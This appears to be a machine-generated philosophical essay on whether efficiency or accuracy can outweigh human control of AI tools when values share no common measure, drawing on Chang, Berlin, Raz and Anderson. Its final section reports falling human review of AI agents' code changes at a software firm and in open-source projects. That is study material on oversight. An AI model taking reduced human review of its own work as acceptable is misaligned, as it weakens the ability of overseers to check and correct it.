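# Whether efficiency or accuracy can outweigh human control in AI tools when values share no common measure

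## What it means to say that efficiency or accuracy outweighs human control

Since 2017, public bodies, companies and research groups have published many sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Many include a principle of autonomy, which says that people should keep control over how much machines decide for them. Few writers take this to mean that people must make every decision themselves. When a machine does a job faster or with fewer mistakes, people often say that efficiency or accuracy "outweighs" the loss of human control.

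AI4People, a European initiative that began in February 2018, stated this idea explicitly. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compares six earlier sets of principles, including the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles and a code from a UK House of Lords committee, and condenses their 47 principles into five. Four come from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it.

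Autonomy works somewhat differently in AI than in medicine. Patients have the right to decide about their treatment and mostly lose that power involuntarily, when illness takes away their capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI willingly give up some of their power to decide. Floridi and colleagues therefore propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to choose which decisions they make and may cede a decision when "overriding reasons, such as efficacy, may outweigh the loss of control". Every delegation should also stay reversible in principle, as when a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) repeats the model and its clause about outweighing almost word for word.

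One object literally outweighs another when it is heavier. A balance can compare flour with brass because both have weight. Many philosophers hold that human control and efficiency share no unit in which both could be measured. If they are right, the clause in the autonomy principle might be false, empty, or perfectly sensible, depending on what "outweigh" means.

### Efficiency, accuracy and human control

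Efficacy is the power to produce an intended result. People who want to hand a decision to a tool usually have something narrower in mind, such as efficiency or accuracy. Efficiency is how much of some result people obtain for a given amount of time, money or labour. Accuracy is how often a tool's outputs match a stated standard of correctness. For a council office that decides housing benefit applications, efficiency might be the number of applications it settles per hour of staff time, and accuracy the share of decisions that agree with the benefit rules as an expert panel would apply them. The office can be efficient but inaccurate if it settles many applications an hour and gets many of them wrong. Accuracy also depends on the standard, so the same decisions may score differently with a different panel or different rules.

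Human control is people's power to decide what an AI tool does, or to check, change and stop it, together with the understanding they need to use that power. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes machines that aid a human decision, such as a calculator used to work out a tip, from machines that substitute for one, such as the banking algorithms that have for years decided who qualifies for a mortgage. People can still have some control over the second kind, for example if a person has to start the machine or can stop it before it acts.

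Understanding belongs in the definition because the power to stop a tool does little for someone who cannot tell when to use it. Floridi and colleagues argue similarly that deciding who should decide requires knowing how the AI would act in people's place. They also warn that badly chosen delegation can reduce people's ability to monitor a system and repair the harm it does. They require every delegation to remain reversible in principle, but a caseworker who has a stop button, forty files an hour and no idea why the tool refused an applicant can reverse the delegation in principle and still have lost most of her control. The pilot's case is better mainly because the pilot knows how to fly and can see the instruments.

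### Values and options

Control, accuracy and efficiency are values. Having a caseworker decide each application and having a tool decide alone are options for running an office, and each option has some amount or kind of each value. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang insists on distinguishing abstract values from the things that bear them, because a claim about values may not hold for the options people choose between.

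Two values are incommensurable when no common unit of measurement exists for them. The idea began in geometry, when the Pythagoreans found that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, which is the square root of 2, cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. Modern mathematics measures both lengths with real numbers, so the example is no longer a true case of missing measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) uses it to show that two things can be compared without a common unit, since the Pythagoreans could still see that the diagonal was longer than the side.

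Ranking two things requires less than measuring them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes scales by the comparisons they allow. On a ratio scale, such as a yardstick, one length can be twice another. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so 20 degrees is ten degrees warmer than 10 degrees but not twice as hot. Both scales are cardinal, meaning they have a unit. An ordinal ranking has no unit and gives only first, second, third. Chang places between cardinal and ordinal scales Derek Parfit's suggestion that some things can be measured imprecisely, with a rough range instead of a single figure.

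Accuracy and efficiency can each be measured on a ratio scale. For example, twenty errors in a thousand are half as many as forty. But philosophers doubt that any single unit measures both accuracy and control. Similarly, a physicist can measure length in metres and mass in kilograms, but has no unit for both and can't use those scales to work out how many metres a kilogram is worth.

Writers use the word "incommensurable" in different senses, which causes confusion. Chang counts six. Two values may be called incommensurable because people cannot fully realise both together, as Isaiah Berlin held of justice and mercy; because they do not reduce to one basic value; because any amount of one beats any amount of the other; because a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in the other; or because they share no common unit. In the sixth sense, the word describes two options that cannot be compared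 at all. Chang would reserve it for the lack of a common unit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommended in its 2021 revision. The encyclopedia's current entry, *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), instead applies the word to options, which are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Andersson and Hsieh concede that this leaves philosophers without a distinct term for things that can be ranked but share no unit. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025), which concerns software agents that pursue several objectives, also treats incommensurability as a relation among options, not objectives.

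The sentence "control and accuracy are incommensurable, but the tool is still better" is consistent in Chang's vocabulary but close to a category mistake in Wang's. It is safest to use two terms, calling values "incommensurable" when they have no common unit and two options "unranked" when neither is better overall and they are not equally good.

### Three readings of "outweighs"

On the shared-scale reading, "outweighs" means what it means at a pan balance. Some scale assigns a number to the accuracy that the council gains and a number to the control that it loses, and the number for accuracy is larger:

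value of accuracy gained > value of control lost

The claim that efficiency or accuracy outweighs human control requires a single scale that measures both sides. The scale does not need a meaningful zero, because only differences matter here, and changing the unit does not change the result. If no such scale exists, the two sides cannot be compared in this way, and the claim fails however accurate the tool is. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) illustrates the problem with careers. Nobody can say that the intellectual satisfaction of philosophy is 1.18 times the financial security of law, or exceeds it by ten "flourishons".

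Much of computing nevertheless works as if values shared a common scale. The New Statesman (2021) published a complaint that typical AI treats values as quantities like length or weight, although "there is no meterstick of human values". In Wang's account of how a self-driving car chooses its path, the planning software multiplies measures of safety, comfort, progress and energy use by weights, adds the results into a single score and takes the path that scores best. This score does not show that safety and comfort have a common unit, since engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody puts the weights forward as a defensible ethical judgement.

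On the better-overall reading, "accuracy outweighs control" means that the option with more accuracy and less control is better, all relevant respects considered. This reading requires less because nobody has to say how much better that option is.

One immigration policy can be more just than another even though justice has no unit. Suppose that under the first policy, officials hear every applicant, apply published criteria and give reasons that the applicant can challenge. Under the second, officials hear nobody and refuse everyone who belongs to a disfavoured religion. The second policy is more just in one respect, because applicants learn the outcome within a day, while hearings take months and long delay wrongs the people who wait. No one could state an exchange rate between prompt answers and equal treatment, but the first policy is still more just overall. Chang concludes from such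 cases that even if equality and fairness do not compare in the abstract, particular policies that display them may well compare with respect to justice.

The same holds for control and efficiency, at least at the extremes. If a hospital could save ten minutes of labour a year by removing every means of stopping an automated drug pump, the loss of control would plainly matter more. But suppose a post office lets a machine sort letters by postcode, ten times as fast as any clerk, and clerks no longer choose the pigeonhole for each letter. Hardly anyone would think the lost control mattered more than the added speed. Chang argues that we should expect such cases because a very good instance of one value can usually be compared with a very poor instance of another, whatever is true of the values themselves.

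Martijn Boot takes an old objection to such rankings from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart granted that a policy may be justified by contributing more to the public good, but observed that when the goods differ in kind, there seems to be no scale for measuring which contribution is greater. Without a scale, the choice looks arbitrary. Chang would object that goods can be compared without a common unit, and the immigration policies suggest that she is right. In her own example, a lifetime achievement contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie does, whether or not a unit measures both. Hart's worry still has some force when the options are closer. Two council members who disagree about the benefits tool cannot settle the matter by measuring, so they have to give each other reasons, which may not settle it either.

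They also have to agree on the respect in which they are comparing the options, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Chalk and cheese can be compared on taste, for example, but no two things can be compared without some such respect. The clause in the autonomy principle doesn't specify one. The tool is clearly better on cost per application, while the caseworker is clearly better at treating applicants as people who can argue with whoever decides about them. Someone who says that accuracy outweighs control "for the purposes of this office" may have already settled the question by choosing those purposes.

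On the remaining reading, "outweighs" only reports what somebody chose. In the revealed-preference approach of the economists Paul Samuelson and John Hicks, as Wang explains it, a shopper who buys three apples and four oranges, when they could also have afforded five apples and two oranges, counts as preferring the bundle with more oranges. A utility function is then any set of numbers that gives preferred bundles higher values. The numbers don't measure inner feelings or imply that apples and oranges share a common substance. Similarly, an observer could say that because the council bought the tool, accuracy outweighed control for the council.

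A report that accuracy outweighed control can be true without a common unit, but it does not justify the choice. If the council had kept its caseworkers, the observer could have said just as truly that control outweighed accuracy. Floridi and colleagues clearly want more than this, because they write of "overriding reasons", and a council would offer reasons to an applicant who asked why no person looked at her file. The shared-scale reading would supply a reason if the scale existed, but the clause does not depend on one, and the better-overall reading fits its wording well. The absence of a common unit therefore does not refute the autonomy principle as Floridi and colleagues state it. It does mean that a particular handover cannot be defended by a calculation showing higher figures for accuracy than for control.

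### When neither option is better

The fact that some options can be ranked does not mean that all can. The standard test for options that seem to have no ranking is the small-improvement argument. Leonard Savage used a related device in 1954 to distinguish preference from indifference, and Joseph Raz later applied the argument to a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Chang illustrates it in *Hard Choices* with two desserts. A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. The kitchen then adds whipped cream to the pie, which clearly improves it. If the diner still does not find the pie tastier than the sorbet, the two desserts were not equally tasty to begin with, because the cream would then have made the pie tastier than the sorbet.

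The same test applies to the council office. In option A, a caseworker decides each application. In option B, a tool decides alone. Suppose caseworkers get 60 applications in a thousand wrong and the tool gets 40 wrong. Option B+ is the same as B, except that the tool gets 39 wrong. The covering consideration is suitability as a way to decide housing-benefit applications, where both correct decisions and a person's power to hear and reconsider a case count. The argument is as follows.

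1. Neither A nor B is better than the other. The tool makes fewer mistakes, but a caseworker can listen to an applicant and change course.
2. B+ is better than B, because it gets one more case in a thousand right and gives up nothing for it.
3. B+ is still not better than A.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than A. B+ would then be better than A, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.

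It follows that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal to it. The two are unranked.

The argument depends on the judgements in steps 1 and 3, which nobody is forced to make. One council member may think that 40 errors against 60 already decides the matter, so she judges B better and the test does not apply. Another may be so evenly torn that one more correct decision tips him towards the tool, in which case the test gives him no reason to deny that A and B were equal. Chang cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that people do make the judgements the argument needs, but this does not show that those judgements are correct.

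For the trial to be fair, the improvement must count under the covering consideration. A free holiday for the council's staff would make B nicer for some people without making it a better way to decide applications, so their indifference to it would prove nothing. The improvement must also be large enough to notice. If one more correct decision in a thousand lies within the margin of error, we can add five instead, just as Chang advises adding a second dollop to the pie, provided that B+ is then definitely better than B and still not better than A.

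A sceptic can reply that one of the options is in fact better, or that they are equal, and that the council does not know which. This reply is weak for dessert, because the diner is the authority on what tastes better to her now, but nobody has such authority over how a council should treat its residents. Chang answers that choosing in such cases requires not knowledge but practical certainty, which is enough confidence for what is at stake. She concedes that higher stakes make it harder to reach. Someone wondering about a kitchen light can be satisfied sooner than someone wondering whether a baby is still in the car. A wrong refusal of housing benefit can make a family lose its home, so the verdict that A and B are unranked is less secure than the same verdict about sorbet and pie. Other philosophers dispute what a successful test establishes. Some attribute the result to vagueness in the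 word "better", while Chang sees a fourth relation, parity, in addition to better, worse and equal. A few deny on logical or linguistic grounds that options can ever be unranked.

When the test does succeed, it is also evidence against a common unit. If A and B each had an exact position on one scale of suitability, one would be higher or they would be equal, so they could not be unranked. The converse does not hold, since values can lack a common unit while the options that bear them have a clear order, as with the immigration policies. A council that learns that control and accuracy are incommensurable therefore still has to examine the two arrangements to find out whether its caseworkers and its tool are unranked.

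The difference between unranked and equal matters in practice. If A and B were equally good, the council would have reason to switch to the tool as soon as the supplier got one more decision in a thousand right, and to switch back as soon as the caseworkers improved by slightly more. If the options are unranked, such small gains don't decide the choice, though large ones may. Suppose the tool's errors fell from 40 in a thousand to one, while caseworkers still wrongly refused or overpaid 60. Some people who could not choose between A and B would now say that the tool is better overall, and that its accuracy outweighs the control the council gives up. They could be right even if they couldn't say how far errors had to fall before this became true.

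## Why control and efficiency may have no common measure

The council can count its tool's errors, but it has no figure for the control that its caseworkers would give up. That may be because nobody has worked one out, but several philosophers have argued that no such figure exists. Some of their arguments, if they succeed, show only that control and accuracy have no common unit, while others would mean that the two arrangements cannot be ranked against each other.

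### Many ends and no single scale

The best-known argument comes from the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who put it forward in his Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin was attacking the belief that all good things must in the end fit together, so that a perfect society would lack nothing of value. People want liberty, equality, justice and happiness, each for its own sake, and they often get more of one by accepting less of another. His argument has roughly this form:

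1. People pursue several ends for their own sake, and none of these ends is a form of another or merely a means to it.
2. The ends conflict, so people sometimes have to give up some of one to get more of another.
3. A single scale for all the ends would have to measure something that they all contain or all serve.
4. There is no such thing, because the ends are separate. So they have no common unit.

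The conclusion would follow even if the ends never conflicted, but it would hardly matter, because people who could achieve all their ends at once would never need to measure one against another.

Berlin objected that grading all values on one scale would turn moral decisions into something a slide rule could in principle work out. He also insisted that someone who gives up liberty for equality or comfort has lost liberty, even if the sacrifice was right, and has not gained some other kind of liberty in exchange. A supplier who tells residents that an accurate tool gives them "more control over their outcomes" confuses two values in a similar way, because the residents may well get better outcomes but have less control.

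The argument covers human control only if people want control for its own sake. This is plausible for decisions about one's own life, since most adults would rather choose their own job or partner than leave the choice to a relative with better judgement. But a caseworker's power over a stranger's benefits is not part of her own freedom, and liking that power gives her no claim to keep it. The applicants and residents have more to lose than she does. Applicants may want to deal with someone who can answer them, and residents govern the office through officials whom they can hold responsible. Anyone who defends human control therefore has to say whose control it is and whom it benefits.

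The weakest premise in Berlin's argument is that a common scale must measure something the ends share. Bread and shoes can be compared by price, although price is not an ingredient of either. Someone could also build a scale for control and accuracy from people's choices, on the assumption that every choice shows how much of one a person would give up for the other. Berlin's argument is good against the idea that a scale already exists for people to discover, but it is weaker against a scale that people construct.

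The lack of a common measure does not prevent people from ranking values. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), Berlin wrote that people must set priorities, though never final ones, and can balance conflicting claims in particular situations.

### Goods that people lose by pricing them

Joseph Raz aims at the stronger conclusion in chapter 13 of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz applies the word "incommensurable" to options, so in the vocabulary used here he is arguing that some of them are unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his main example, in which someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. People typically find such an offer insulting as well as unattractive. Raz explains the indignation by what it would mean to consider the price. Part of being someone's companion, on his view, is judging that companionship and money do not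 compare. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. Some goods, such as companionship, are open only to people who hold that these goods and money are unranked.
2. Shared conventions, including this refusal to compare, partly make those goods what they are.
3. People do have such goods.
4. So for the people who have them, the good and the money really are unranked.

Raz says that someone who chooses money over companionship is not capable of companionship, though the life they have chosen may be fulfilling in many ways. He does not claim that companionship is worth more than any sum, because that would make the choice contrary to reason, and he denies that it is.

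Some kinds of human control resemble companionship in this respect. Suppose a software firm offers a judge £500 for each case she lets its tool decide. A judge who wonders whether £500 is enough has stopped thinking as a judge should, and the same is true of a citizen who asks how much he could sell his vote for. Raz's argument explains well why offering only money for control is offensive.

This argument is less useful against accuracy. Nobody would call the judge corrupt for asking whether the tool would convict fewer innocent people, because wanting to decide correctly is part of her job. Savings are not always like the offer to the spouse either. The husband who would angrily refuse the cheque might still take a month's work abroad because his family needs the wages. A council that buys a cheaper tool to keep its library open is more like the husband who works abroad than one who takes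 the cheque.

People may also need to believe something that isn't true. A boxer may have to believe that he will win in order to fight well, and still lose. Likewise, companions may have to believe that companionship and money cannot be compared, and be wrong. Raz can answer that nobody's belief makes a boxer win, whereas people's conventions help to make companionship what it is. But Chang objects that whether two goods can be compared then seems to depend on which conventions a person takes part in. This would be awkward for defenders of human control. If people grew used to machines deciding their benefits and stopped thinking of a hearing as beyond price, the argument would no longer apply to hearings, however much applicants had lost.

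Psychologists have some evidence that people refuse to put a price on certain goods, as Raz claims. Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked people to choose between commodities, money and "noncommodities" such as friendship, which either cannot be traded or lose value when they are. Participants tended to choose the noncommodities, and they found choices between noncommodities and money the easiest. Beattie and Barlas concluded that participants were following a rule rather than calculating a trade-off. The results don't support Raz's further claim that the options are unranked, since people who pick friendship over money, and find the choice easy, may simply think friendship is better.

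### Different ways of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They love their children, respect their colleagues and admire paintings, but merely use a screwdriver. For her, calling something good roughly means saying that it is rational to value it, that is, to hold a favourable attitude towards it that survives reflection. She adds that a judgement that one good is better overall than another is true or false only if comparing them serves some practical purpose. When it serves none, she calls the two goods incommensurable.

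Anderson describes three situations in which nobody has a good reason to compare goods. Comparing may be pointless, as with ranking all the world's works of art by aesthetic value. It may be better to choose on a whim, as on a free Sunday afternoon. Or the two goods may play such different roles in a person's thinking that weighing them against each other makes no sense. Anderson imagines someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Such a person would ordinarily ask what she owes her mother and what she owes her friend, rather than which of them has more value.

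Her account fits the benefits office fairly well. The council uses the tool and values its speed as it would a photocopier's. It ought to respect its applicants, which may require someone to listen to them. On this view, the council should first ask what it owes an applicant, then look for the most efficient way to provide it. The view also implies that a manager who tried to add respect for applicants and minutes per file into a single total would misunderstand what respect is.

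Chang answers each of Anderson's points. People sometimes do need to compare goods that it would usually be silly to compare. They can leave few choices to whim. And the case of the mother and the friend rules out comparison only if two goods must share some property to be compared, which Chang denies. Her first answer matters most for AI tools. It may be pointless to rank hearings against speed in general, but a council that can fund either longer hearings or faster payments has a good reason to compare them when it sets its budget. By Anderson's own test, the comparison can then be true or false.

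If Anderson is right about some pair of goods, neither is better and no overall ranking of them exists. This is a stronger conclusion than Berlin's. But her argument works best where nobody has to choose, and people deciding whether to hand work to a machine do have to choose. She could reply that a council can settle the matter by asking what it owes people, without comparing values. That may be right, and in some cases it would be a better way to decide. Yet a council that concluded it owed applicants a hearing, even if that meant slower payments, would still have ranked its two options, by obligation instead of by amount of value.

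### Losses that the gain does not replace

A further argument starts from how people feel after choosing well. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a pupil has to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying at home with his mother, who depends on him. Whichever he chooses, something is left undone that he had good reason to do. Philosophers such as Bernard Williams and David Wiggins take cases of this kind to show that the values on the two sides are not amounts of a single thing. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

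1. If two options differed only in how much of one thing they contained, someone who took the larger amount would have nothing to regret. Nobody who takes £20 instead of £10 misses the ten.
2. People who choose the better option sometimes rightly regret what they gave up.
3. So those options do not differ only in how much of one thing they contain.

A woman whom the benefits tool correctly refuses would, before the tool, have told her story to someone across a desk. With the tool, twenty more applicants in every thousand get a correct decision. The new arrangement may be better, but those twenty decisions do not replace her conversation, because they went to other people and were a different kind of thing.

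The premise about money holds for money but is doubtful elsewhere. A lifeboat crew that can reach either five swimmers or one, and rescues the five, can compare its options by the number of lives. But the five do not replace the one, and the crew will still grieve for him. James Griffin calls this irreplaceability and warns that people easily mistake it for a failure of comparison. Michael Stocker makes a related point about a single value, pleasure. Someone can choose the better of two pleasures and still want the other, because one is languorous and the other piquant.

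Henry Richardson disagrees with Griffin about the hardest cases. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, Sophie must choose which of her two children will live. Griffin could say that the same consideration, a child's life, is at stake on both sides. Richardson replies that a loving parent cherishes what is particular to each child, and that the choice is tragic because Sophie cannot measure what she loves in each of them on one scale. He is probably right about Sophie, but his explanation depends on her love for two individuals. A housing office does not love its applicants, so his explanation has little bearing on the choice between a caseworker and a tool.

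Regret therefore does not even show that a common unit is missing. Nor can it show that the options are unranked, because the argument begins with someone who has chosen the better one. It does correct the common assumption that when one side outweighs the other, the gain cancels the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers question this assumption. If they are right, a council can hold that accuracy outweighs control and still owe its applicants something for the loss, such as the name and telephone number of a person who can reopen a file.

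### Control as a means to good results

These arguments lose much of their force if human control is valuable only for its results. Value monists hold that all values are forms of, or means to, one basic value, which for the utilitarians John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick was happiness. A monist can treat human control like a smoke alarm, which people have because it saves lives and would not keep in a house that could not burn. On this view, caseworkers check applications only to catch mistakes. If the tool makes fewer mistakes without their corrections, the checks do harm and the council should end them. Accuracy is then the test of whether control is worth having, so it makes no sense to weigh one against the other.

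The history of lifts gives the view some support. Operators used to drive them, and hardly anyone now feels less free for pressing a button instead. Much of what people call a wish for control may be a fear of mistakes, which fades when mistakes become rare.

Monists also argue on theoretical grounds that if the council says the tool is better overall, it should be able to say in what way. If the answer is "better for residents", then what is good for residents looks like the one value the council was measuring all along. Donald Regan goes furthest, holding that of any two things whose value people can sensibly ask about, either one is better or they are exactly equal.

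Richardson's distinction between strong and weak commensurability shows where this argument goes too far. Under strong commensurability, the same value settles every conflict. Under weak commensurability, some value settles each conflict, but it may be a different one each time. A council might compare two ways of deciding benefits by their fairness and two bus routes by their convenience. It would then always have a value to judge by, without one basic value behind all its judgments. Monism does not guarantee a common unit either. Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and Chang points out that two options could then be incomparable even if pleasure were the only value at stake.

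The claim that accuracy is the test of control should trouble even monists, because the standard used to count errors may itself be bad. Suppose the benefit rules count a student lodger's rent in a way that drives some families into debt. A tool that applied the rules perfectly would have an error rate of zero and still drive those families into debt, whereas a caseworker who heard the same story from six families in a month might get the rules changed. Someone who thinks control is purely a means still has to ask how people's lives go under each arrangement, and the error rate measures only part of that.

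### Reasons to value deciding for its own sake

We can test whether control is only a means to good results by holding the results fixed and checking whether anything is lost. Suppose a committee of experts would pass exactly the same by-laws as the elected council. Most residents would still object if the committee replaced the council, because they want to govern themselves as well as live under good rules.

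A monist can reply that nobody really imagines the results as fixed. People know that unelected committees tend to go wrong in time, and this knowledge may explain their reaction. The reply has some force against all examples about the future, but less against a decision already made that everybody agrees was correct.

The woman whom the tool correctly refused has not lost any money that was due to her. She may still want answerability, which means knowing who decided and hearing the reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise and who will take responsibility. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, a 2024 article on AI judges, argues similarly that people expect judges both to reach the right outcome and to reach it for the right reasons. According to the article, an AI judge would reach its outcomes through statistical correlations and causal inferences, so it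 would fail to meet the second expectation even if nobody could tell its decisions from a human judge's.

The claim about what people may expect of a judge is more persuasive than the claim about machines, which is supposed to hold for every future system. The claim about judges also does not automatically favour people, because a tired caseworker who refuses an applicant out of habit has not decided for the right reasons either. If answerability is what matters, a council has to give its caseworkers the time and understanding they need to answer for their decisions.

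Control may also matter because denying it to people can express a low view of their standing. Officials who hear an applicant treat her as someone whose account could change their minds. Officials who only process her data may get everything right and still treat her as just another case. Adult patients object for the same reason when a doctor talks about them to their daughter instead of talking to them, even if the treatment is correct.

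Together these reasons make it hard to believe that control is only a means to accuracy, but they are little help in judging how much control is worth. A clerk's choice of pigeonhole for a letter has almost nothing to do with self-government or anyone's standing, which is why the post office gave up so little. Residents can also exercise self-government by voting for a tool, provided that they can vote it out again. The reasons support the premise Berlin's argument depends on, that control is an end in itself for some people in some decisions, but the council could still find that large gains in accuracy matter more.

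### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure how much people value deciding for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired participants as a principal and an agent. The principal started with the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, but could hand that right to the agent. Some projects were better for the principal and others for the agent. More effort made success more likely but cost whoever chose it more money.

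Principals did this by naming the lowest effort from the agent at which they would give up the right to decide. The agent chose an effort without knowing that minimum and received the right only if the effort met it. Under these rules, a principal did best by naming the exact point at which keeping the right and giving it up were equally attractive to her. At that point she faced two lotteries with definite probabilities and payments, only one of which came with the right to decide.

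In a separate part of the experiment, the same people stated how much certain money each lottery was worth to them when neither came with the right to decide. Principals who cared only about results would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, principals placed a 16.7 per cent higher value on the lottery they would have got by delegating. So if the lottery with control was worth 100 francs to a principal, she typically refused to delegate until the other was worth about 117, in effect giving up 17 francs to keep the decision. A large majority of participants placed some such value on deciding.

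The result counts against the instrumental view as a description of what people want, because comparing the lotteries separates the wish to decide from the wish for good results. It doesn't show that people are right to want to decide, since people also pay for things they have no good reason to want, such as avoiding the number 13. The participants were also giving up the decision to another person with interests of their own, and they might have asked for less, or more, in return for handing it to a machine.

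Someone who believes in a common measure will point out that the premium is a sum of money. If people give up 17 francs to make a decision themselves, then they evidently do trade control against money, and a council could in principle compare its residents' premium with what the tool saves. The experiment is better evidence for this argument than a survey, because participants who overstated their wish for control would have lost by it.

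However, the 17 francs measure what a person in a laboratory would give up for the right to choose a project. Raz could easily accept this, since a person can have such a right without regarding it as beyond price. Asking a juror how much money she would sell her verdict for would be a different experiment, and her refusal to name a sum would not mean that the sum was very high. An average also doesn't settle what the council should do for an applicant whose own premium is much larger than her neighbour's. Bartling and colleagues measured a preference, and a preference can have a price whether or not the values behind it share a unit. The experiment does little to settle the dispute about a common measure, though it makes it harder to claim that people care only about outcomes.

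### Incommensurability and the automation of legal work

Some writers, including the Australian legal scholar Allan McCay, argue that if values have no common measure, machines will have difficulty deciding between them. McCay makes this argument in *Apples and oranges* (AI & Society, 2025), which he has summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum. Much legal work involves values too different in kind for a single metric, such as justice and efficiency, or rights and risk. McCay expects this to slow the full automation of such work, but not to stop it. He adds that a system that excels at other tasks but cannot resolve these conflicts rationally would be only "super-ish", not superintelligent. It would also be harder to align with human values, because it would have to choose between outcomes that it could not compare on a shared scale.

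McCay's clearest example appears in an earlier piece for Australian lawyers, LSJ's *Apples, oranges and interdisciplinary teams*. A sentencing judge considers both how blameworthy the offender is and how much the community needs protection. McCay asks how many units of one are worth a unit of the other, and answers that no metric exists from which an algorithm could work this out. Developers might get numbers by copying judges' past sentences. He thinks this would work least well in situations unlike the old cases, where human judgement might still be necessary.

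But judges have no such units either. McCay, following the late judge and philosopher David Hodgson, holds that conscious human beings can still respond rationally to incommensurable values. If Hodgson is right, the lack of a common metric cannot by itself prevent a machine from responding rationally. McCay therefore needs another reason to think that machines require a metric when people do not, and he points to what he calls AI's quantitative paradigm, in which a system maximises some value. That fairly describes software that adds up weighted scores, but it is less clearly true of a system that learns from written judgments and produces arguments, even though that system also does arithmetic internally. The numbers in such a system need not stand for units of blame or protection, any more than the electrical signals in a judge's brain do.

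*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) gives a reason that depends less on how machines calculate. It argues that because values are plural, incompatible and incommensurable, questions about how people ought to act do not form an orderly system, which makes them hard for AI to model comprehensively. A machine that knew the right answer to a thousand cases might therefore be unable to infer the next one. The paper concludes that human agency remains indispensable in deciding what to do. But the same disorder would also hamper a human judge who reasoned from precedent, so it favours human control only if people have some other way of seeing what a new case requires.

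In *An incommensurability benchmark*, a 2026 forum post, McCay allows that models might get better at new choices of this kind and suggests a sort of Turing test to find out. It is not obvious how to mark such a test. If examiners scored a model by how often it agreed with judges, they would be measuring imitation, which McCay already distrusts. If the options in a question were unranked, no single answer would be correct. Examiners could still include clear cases, in which one option is plainly better although no unit measures it, and check whether the model identifies the better option. They could also check whether it treats a slight improvement to one of two unranked options as decisive, which it should not. A good result would address McCay's doubts about the model's ability, but not the complaint of the woman who wanted a person to explain her refusal.

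## Reviewing code written by AI: speed and human review in one score

Software firms seem better able than the council to measure what they give up, because they can count how much code they produce and how much of it people read. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of changes that a colleague reads before they go into the shared program. The colleague can ask questions, demand corrections or reject the changes. She also learns how the new code works, which she will need to know when it breaks.

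AI coding agents, programs that write and edit software on instruction, now produce changes faster than people can read them. A firm can hold every change until someone has read it or accept some unread. Since the firm has numbers for both its speed and how much of the code people read, a manager may well combine them into a single score and pick the policy that scores highest.

### A company that set out to double its output

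*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. Productivity meant the number of pull requests per engineer per month that the company accepted into its code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company set no limit on the use of AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

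Developers began using AI in different months. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. This keeps a company-wide rise in output from being mistaken for an effect of AI. Other explanations are still possible, because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

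Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of the rise was a general trend at the company. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, starting with a jump of about 12 per cent and building up over months of use.

Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment.

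The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they claim no more than that because these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. When a mistake goes unnoticed because nobody read the code, the company won't undo the change until the mistake causes damage.

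Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that people are reading less closely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per line on changes with traces of AI use, and 46 per cent as many on other changes, as they had in early 2024, before coding agents were common. Hurried reading would explain this, but so would better code, which gives reviewers less to comment on, or longer changes, which lower the rate even if a reviewer writes as much as before.

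*Who Finishes the Job?*, a 2026 study of follow-up fixes, cites a finding that 61.4 per cent of AI agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Studies disagree about whether AI-written code takes more rounds of review when people do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found 11.8 per cent more rounds than for human-written code, but He and colleagues found no increase at their company.

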